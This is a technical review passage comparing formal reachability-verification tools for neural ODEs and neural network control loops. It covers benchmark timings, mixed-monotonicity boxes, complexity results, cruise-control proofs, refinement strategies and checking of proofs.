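
Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that Flow\* was fastest on the linear spiral and that NNVODE beat JuliaReach in 4 of the 12 tests, although they describe JuliaReach as the fastest tool "across the board". NNVODE and JuliaReach took similar times on the spirals and the shorter attractor runs. NNVODE was almost four times as fast as JuliaReach on the longest attractor run, but JuliaReach was 21 to 29 times as fast as NNVODE on the cartpole.

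JuliaReach also produced smaller sets than NNVODE on every model except the linear spiral. On the cartpole, NNVODE took longer and still gave a less accurate result. GoTube's sets were usually the largest, and the gap widened on the more complex models. GoTube's guarantee is also only probabilistic, at a confidence level the user chooses.

Computing time does not depend only on the number of states. NNVODE took 46 seconds for the two-dimensional nonlinear spiral but only 7.5 seconds for the five-dimensional attractor, both over ten seconds of simulated time. Computing time rose sharply for the twelve-state cartpole, but the cartpole also has a different kind of equation, so these tests do not isolate the effect of dimension.

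Tuning may have influenced the results too. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they are not experts on every tool. They tried about three to five combinations of settings per model and reported the best result. This matters most for Flow\*, which failed on every nonlinear model. Flow\* also needs an equation written out for each state, while the other tools accept the network as matrices. Its failures show only that these settings did not work within two hours, not that Flow\* cannot analyse these models. Better settings might also have reduced NNVODE's time on the cartpole.

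In 2023 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues repeated the ten-second attractor test with NNV 2.0. The test took 3.01 seconds instead of 7.5, but they ran it on a different computer.

### Mixed monotonicity and the 2026 rerun

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), from Gustave Eiffel University, replaces zonotopes with boxes to save time. Boxes are simpler sets, and the method tracks only their lower and upper limits.

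In some systems, raising one state never lowers the rate of change of another. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the starting box then bound all the others, so two simulations suffice. Most neural ODEs lack this property, so the method constructs a system that has it, with twice as many variables. Half track the lower limits and half track the upper limits. If z₂ pushes z₁ down, for example, the lower limit of z₁ depends on the upper limit of z₂. A single simulation of the doubled system gives the final box.

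The box can become very loose. For the rotation dz₁/dt = −z₂, dz₂/dt = z₁, the width w of a square box satisfies dw/dt = w and grows like eᵗ, although the true set only rotates. After one full turn, the wrapping effect has made the box about 535 times as wide as the true set.

The verifier TNODEV uses this method for nonlinear blocks. In June 2026, Sayed and colleagues compared it with NNV 2.0 and with CORA run directly. They defined the size of a set as the nth root of its volume, where n is the number of states. This is the side length of an n-dimensional cube with the same volume.

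| Model | Tool | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral | TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 s |
| Nonlinear spiral | NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 s |
| Nonlinear spiral | CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 s |
| Attractor | TNODEV | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| Attractor | NNV 2.0 | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| Attractor | CORA | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

On the spiral, TNODEV was 14 times as fast as NNV, but its set was four times as large, as expected from the rotation example. On the attractor, TNODEV was faster than NNV and its reported set size was also smaller.

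The sizes are not fully comparable, because Sayed and colleagues measured the actual volume of CORA's zonotope but only the volume of the smallest upright box around NNV's star set. Exact volumes take too much computation for general star sets. The box overstates the size of NNV's set whenever the set is tilted. A square standing on one corner has a size 41% larger by the box measure than by its true area. The 9% gap between NNV and CORA on the spiral could therefore come entirely from the measurement. On the attractor, TNODEV's box is smaller than the box around NNV's set, but NNV's set itself may be smaller than TNODEV's box.

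The times also need careful interpretation. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear blocks, so the sixfold difference between them probably reflects different settings of the same library. TNODEV also uses CORA, to compute the rough enclosure of all states up to the end time that it needs before constructing the doubled system. Sayed and colleagues omit this step from their list of the operations in one TNODEV call. Either CORA runs with much coarser settings for this step than in the direct comparison, or the 0.30 seconds don't include it.

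Fast, loose boxes are most useful together with refinement, which TNODEV also applies to the cartpole.

### Proposed remedies

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues name the poor scaling of nonlinear blocks as one of their main difficulties and suggest two remedies. One is better hybridisation, which divides the state space into regions and uses a separate linear approximation in each. Recent versions use smaller regions. The error bound scales with the square of a region's radius, so halving the radius cuts the bound to about a quarter. However, smaller regions mean there are more to process, and their number can grow quickly with the number of state variables.

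The other suggestion is Koopman linearisation, which adds new variables until the equation becomes linear. Take the system dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁². It is nonlinear because of the square. With a third variable z₃ = z₁², the equations become

dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₃, dz₃/dt = −2z₃

and all three are linear. The fast methods for linear blocks then apply, although the starting set is now curved because z₃ must equal z₁². The spiral results show the possible gain, since NNVODE took 7 to 8 seconds on the linear version and 46 to 47 on the nonlinear one. For a tanh network, however, a finite list of extra variables will not usually make the equation exactly linear. The linear model is then an approximation, and a sound verifier has to bound its error as well.

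Xie and Alanwar instead propose replacing the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of the set and may fail towards the edges. For tanh near 0.5, it converges only within a radius of about 1.65, the distance to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite. Beyond this radius, raising the degree makes the error larger. Chebyshev polynomials fit the whole interval and have no such limit. In tests on control loops, this change alone turned some verdicts from "unknown" to "proved". The guarantees cover discrete-time models, so a neural ODE would also need a bound on the difference between the discrete steps and the exact solution.

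### Whether the cost is inherent

A better algorithm can help only if the problem itself allows it. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that some neural ODE verification problems are hard with only five states. Their problem asks whether any starting point in a given region leads to a target region within a given number of steps, T. They obtain three results:

- If T is written out in full, as T marks, the problem is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an efficient general method.
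- If T is written in ordinary digits, so that a short input can specify an enormous number of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete. No method can solve all such cases in polynomial time.
- Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every case.

The proof uses a small network that simulates a computer. The network stores the computer's memory in the digits of a few numbers, and each pass carries out part of a computation. Deciding whether the network ever reaches the target region is therefore equivalent to deciding whether a program ever accepts its input. One coordinate permanently flags starting points that do not encode a valid memory, so they cannot produce false answers. The network has width 4, and converting it to a neural ODE adds a fifth dimension.

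The theorem does not cover the models in NNVODE's nonlinear tests. It concerns piecewise-affine equations, while the spiral, attractor and cartpole models use tanh. The theorem's equations also change from one time interval to the next, whereas NNVODE's g depends only on the state. Most importantly, the theorem is about a discretised model that advances in steps of length 1, while NNVODE's guarantee is about the exact continuous solution, which may differ considerably from those steps. Bournez and colleagues leave open both the extension to tanh neural ODEs and the continuous case. They expect some restricted networks to be easier, such as those that never move two states further apart.

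This kind of hardness also doesn't rule out a fast sound method. The theorem applies to algorithms that always return a correct yes or no, while NNVODE may return "unknown". A tool can quickly compute an over-approximation for every model, as long as it leaves some cases undecided.

Bournez and colleagues suggest that their result explains why verifiers' performance degrades rapidly as the integration time grows. NNVODE's measurements do not show such a rapid slowdown. When the simulated time rose twentyfold, its computing time rose only about sixfold on the attractor and twelvefold on the cartpole. The theorem also fixes the number of states at five and lets the number of steps grow, so it doesn't show how adding states affects the difficulty of verification. On the cartpole, where NNVODE took longest, JuliaReach produced a tighter set in 35.5 seconds instead of 834.7. Most of NNVODE's time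 there therefore came from its method or settings rather than the problem itself.

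## Chained blocks, control loops and what a proof covers

A general neural ODE can combine ordinary layers with linear and nonlinear ODE blocks, so NNVODE may have to switch between star sets and zonotopes from one part to the next. The same procedure can analyse a neural network that repeatedly controls a machine. In both cases the proof covers a mathematical model, so applying it to running software or a real machine takes further work.

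### The layer-by-layer algorithm

NNVODE starts with the input set and handles one layer at a time:

1. If the layer is an ODE block, the tool looks up the end time, or the whole time interval if the requirement covers the trajectory. It uses star sets for a linear block and calls CORA with zonotopes for a nonlinear one.
2. If the layer is an ordinary one, the tool uses star sets. ReLU, convolution and pooling layers have both an exact and an approximate method, while tanh and sigmoid layers have only an approximate one.
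3. The tool converts the resulting set if the next layer needs a different representation, and passes it on.

If every method in the chain is sound, the final set is sound too, because each layer receives a set that contains all reachable values. But each layer also processes any unreachable points in that set, so an early error affects every later layer.

Converting a zonotope to a star set loses no information, since every zonotope is a star set. Converting a star set to a zonotope can lose information, because a zonotope cannot keep the inequalities that link the star set's weights. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and two ReLU neurons receive x + 1 and x. The approximate star-set method encloses their pairs of outputs in a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest zonotope around this triangle has twice its area, and the smallest axis-aligned box has four times its area.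 The box includes the point (0, 1), which is impossible because the first output is 0 only when x = −1, and the second output is then also 0. A nonlinear ODE block would carry such impossible states forward.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention these conversions but do not say which zonotope NNVODE uses. Their image classifiers avoid the loss because all the ODE blocks are linear, so star sets suffice throughout. TNODEV used boxes inside the ODE block instead and verified 20 fewer of the 50 images.

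### Six random networks

To test longer chains, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues generated six random networks with two nonlinear ODE blocks each. Every network has an ordinary layer before, between and after the blocks, and all layers use tanh. The table gives the computation times in seconds for three sizes of input uncertainty.

| Network | States per ODE block | Inputs | ±0.01 | ±0.02 | ±0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
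| XS | 2 | 1 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 3 | 2 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 4 | 2 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| L | 4 | 3 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
| XL | 5 | 3 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 5 | 4 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of ODE states affects the time most, while extra inputs and outputs matter little. M and L support this, since both have four states and take similar times at the two smaller uncertainties.

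They also note two exceptions, which they do not explain. The first run of XS took 57 seconds, although the same network needed only about 3 seconds for larger input sets. One-off set-up time could account for this. XL took 1,226 seconds at the largest uncertainty, five times as long as XXL. The ODE blocks in these two networks have the same number of states and neurons, so size cannot explain the difference. The random weights probably explain it, for example if they make trajectories spread apart and the linearisation error compound. The test can't confirm this, because it included only one network of each size and the set sizes were not published.

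### Control loops as chains

A neural network controller reads the state of the system it controls, called the plant, at regular intervals and issues a command. The plant then follows its differential equation until the next command. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observe that this loop is a special case of a general neural ODE if a neural ODE describes the plant. Unrolling the loop gives a chain that alternates between the controller's layers and the plant's ODE block, once per control step.

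Each layer in a chain receives only the previous layer's output, so the controller has to output the plant's state as well as the command. ReLU layers can pass a number x through unchanged with two extra neurons, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Inside the ODE block, the command c can be an extra state with dc/dt = 0, which holds it constant until the next control step. NNV has a separate software class for control systems, so users do not have to build this chain themselves.

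### Adaptive cruise control

The main example is a car that follows another at a safe distance. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set out the standard version, which is a benchmark in an annual verification competition. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which follow

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. A network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons chooses the command for the following car every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed.

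At the start, the lead car receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must be at least

10 + 1.4 × (speed of the following car)

in metres. The unrolled chain has 50 copies of the controller and 50 ODE blocks. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s.

This scenario isn't very demanding. If the following car held a speed of 30.2 m/s, the gap would shrink in the worst case from 79 m to about 67 m, still above the safe distance of about 52 m. The controller therefore doesn't have to brake during the five seconds, as long as it doesn't speed the car up much.

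Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed the same controller with three plants: the original equations, and a linear and a nonlinear neural ODE trained on simulation data. NNVODE proved all three safe, taking 0.86 seconds for the linear neural ODE, 14.9 seconds for the original equations and 998.7 seconds for the nonlinear neural ODE. In 2023 the group used NNV 2.0 to repeat the proof for the nonlinear neural ODE.

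The analysis took 67 times as long with the nonlinear network as with the original equations, although there was little nonlinearity for the network to learn. At these speeds the drag term is only about 0.1 or less, and everything else in the original equations is linear. The linear neural ODE gave the largest reachable set, but this may be due to a difference between the models rather than a looser approximation. The direct method guarantees nothing between time steps, but this is unlikely to matter here because the distance between the cars changes by less than a metre in 0.1 seconds.

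Published descriptions of the nonlinear plant disagree on whether its output layer has a tanh. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list one, which would keep every rate of change between −1 and 1, but the original equations give the lead car a rate of about −4.1 when it starts braking. Sayed and colleagues describe the plant without the final tanh, which is more plausible.

### From the learned plant to the car

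The two neural ODE proofs apply to the learned plants. To extend them to a real car, an engineer needs a limit on how much the car's behaviour can differ from the model's. If the model's distance between the cars is off by at most e₁ metres and its speed for the following car by at most e₂ m/s, the requirement still holds as long as the computed safety margin is at least e₁ + 1.4e₂ metres.

Such limits are hard to obtain from the equations alone. Suppose the learned and true rates of change differ by at most δ, and the learned equation has Lipschitz constant L. Grönwall's inequality limits the difference between the two trajectories at time t to δ(e^(Lt) − 1)/L. With L = 2 and t = 5, this is about 11,000 times δ, which is too loose to be useful. A better approach is to add an unknown error of up to δ to the learned equation and compute the reachable set for all such errors, with the controller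 in the loop.

In *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayed (2026) describes a similar transfer between a neural ODE and a residual network, a conventional network whose layers add a correction to their input. The method uses a proven bound on the difference between the two models. Enlarging one model's reachable set by this bound gives a set that contains the other's outputs, so a safety proof can cover both. Sayed can derive the bound because both models have known equations. For a car, δ has to come from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which they were made. Sensor errors and brake delays also need bounds.

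### Exact solutions and numerical solvers

NNVODE analyses the exact solution of the differential equation, but software that runs a neural ODE usually approximates that solution in steps, and the approximation can behave differently. For dz/dt = −3z with starting values from 1 to 2, the exact states at time 1 range from about 0.05 to 0.10. A simple solver that takes one step of length 1 computes z₀ − 3z₀ = −2z₀, so its results range from −4 to −2. A proof that z stays positive under the equation would therefore not hold for this program.

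Practical solvers usually adapt their step size. They compute each step with two methods, estimate the error from the difference, and lengthen or shorten the step accordingly. The step size therefore depends on the input, so a set of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps.

GAINS, the rival method from 2022, makes these sequences manageable by restricting the solver's step sizes. After each step, the solver can only keep the step size, multiply it by a fixed whole number such as 2, or divide it by that number and try again. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) represents the possible sequences as a graph whose nodes are pairs of a time and a step size. For example, a solver that starts with a step of ½ may accept it and reach (½, ½), or reject it and continue from (0, ¼). When several sequences reach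 the same node, GAINS merges their bounds. The number of steps to analyse then grows roughly with the square of the end time instead of exponentially.

Zeqiri and colleagues also found that, in MNIST classifiers with standard training, they could change the solver's step sequence for 98.9% of images by perturbing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels did not necessarily change, since an accurate solver can reach nearly the same result by different steps.

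On the same dataset, GAINS proved robustness to perturbations of 0.1 for 89.0% of test images, counting only correctly labelled ones. That perturbation is almost 13 times the largest full-image perturbation in NNVODE's experiments, but the results are not directly comparable. Zeqiri and colleagues trained this network to make proofs easier, which lowered its ordinary accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%. With standard training, GAINS proved no images robust at that perturbation.

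A GAINS proof covers the discrete computation of its own modified solver, so it applies only if the model is deployed with that solver. An NNVODE proof can also cover a deployed model if the proof's safety margin exceeds a proven bound on the solver's error. Sayed's result gives such a bound for the simplest case, because the residual network corresponds to one step of the simple solver above.

### Counterexamples and refinement

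If one reachability computation leaves a property unproved, splitting the input set into smaller parts may help. TNODEV combines this refinement with a search for counterexamples:

1. TNODEV simulates the model from the corners and centre of the input box and from random points inside it. If any result violates the requirement, it returns "falsified" and the violating trajectory.
2. Otherwise, it computes a box around the reachable set. If the whole box meets the requirement, the input set is safe.
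3. If not, TNODEV halves the input box along one dimension and repeats step 2 for each half, with several boxes in parallel.
4. It returns "safe" once it has proved every part, or "unknown" after 5,000 iterations or two hours.

The choice of dimension matters because halving each of 12 dimensions once would produce 4,096 parts. Sayed and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which dimension to split. The first splits the widest dimension. The second multiplies each width by a bound on how strongly that state can affect the rates of change, and splits the dimension with the largest product. The third moves the box slightly in each dimension and measures how the width of the computed output changes, which requires an extra reachability computation per dimension.

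| Model | Splitting rule | Time | Iterations | Verdict | Parts proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Widest | 2.73 min | 2,037 | Safe | 1,019 |
| Cartpole | Sensitivity | 56 s | 63 | Safe | 32 |
| Cartpole | Output width | 54.03 min | 5,000 | Unknown | 0 |
| Cruise control, linear | Widest | 4.78 min | 15 | Safe | 8 |
| Cruise control, linear | Sensitivity | 2.72 min | 7 | Safe | 4 |
| Cruise control, linear | Output width | 120 min | 1,087 | Unknown | 0 |
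| Cruise control, nonlinear | Widest | 20.03 min | 41 | Safe | 21 |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | Sensitivity | 29.61 min | 37 | Safe | 19 |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | Output width | 120 min | 607 | Unknown | 0 |

On the cartpole, the sensitivity rule needed 32 parts instead of 1,019 and took about a third of the time. The output-width rule failed on all three models, even though the other rules proved the same properties. An "unknown" verdict can therefore result from poor splitting and is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

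TNODEV proved the requirement for NNVODE's original cruise-control problem in one reachability computation, without refinement. To exercise the refinement loop, Sayed and colleagues made the speed ranges ten times as wide, to 31–33 m/s for the lead car and 29–31 m/s for the following car. If the following car held its speed, this change would reduce the worst-case margin from about 15 m to about 5 m. They did not test whether NNV, which computes tighter sets, could prove the requirement for the wider ranges without splitting them.

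NNVODE users can also split an input set by hand and analyse each part, since the proofs for the parts together cover the whole set. Splitting helps most when there are few inputs, and much less for images in which every pixel can change.

### Checking the results themselves

A sound algorithm gives no guarantee if the software implementing it has a bug or mishandles rounding. TNODEV, for instance, obtains its boxes from an ordinary numerical solver, and Sayed and colleagues describe no allowance for the solver's error. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, propose checking each result with a separate program instead of verifying the whole tool. Their approach works for Taylor models, the enclosures that Flow\* and JuliaReach compute.

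In one example, dx/dt = x², the starting value z lies between 1 and 1.25, and the end time is 1/8. A tool proposes that the solution stays within 0.125 of the polynomial z + z²t. For every curve within this distance, the checker calculates the rate of change given by the equation and integrates it from the starting value. The resulting curves differ from the polynomial by between −0.047 and 0.082, which is inside the proposed range. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution is also inside that range. For longer times, the checker repeats this test at every step and confirms that each step's starting set contains the previous step's end set.

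Qian and Platzer implemented the checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and applied it to 17 results from three tools. It proved all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach. A rejection does not by itself show that a computed set is wrong, but Qian and Platzer then found errors in both tools' software on a simple equation. The errors are tiny but break soundness. The solver that JuliaReach uses gave an upper limit about 0.0000018 below the true value, and Flow\* reported that a requirement held although a trajectory violated it by about 0.00000005.

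The checker does not yet cover NNVODE's results. It accepts only polynomial equations and Taylor models, and Qian and Platzer leave set-based methods such as CORA's to future work. A tanh block can be made polynomial by adding states. If s = tanh(u), then ds/dt = (1 − s²) du/dt, so each tanh neuron can become a state. The nonlinear spiral would grow from two states to twelve, and its starting set would need an enclosure consistent with s = tanh(u). Even then, the checker would need a Taylor model, whereas NNVODE produces zonotopes and star sets.
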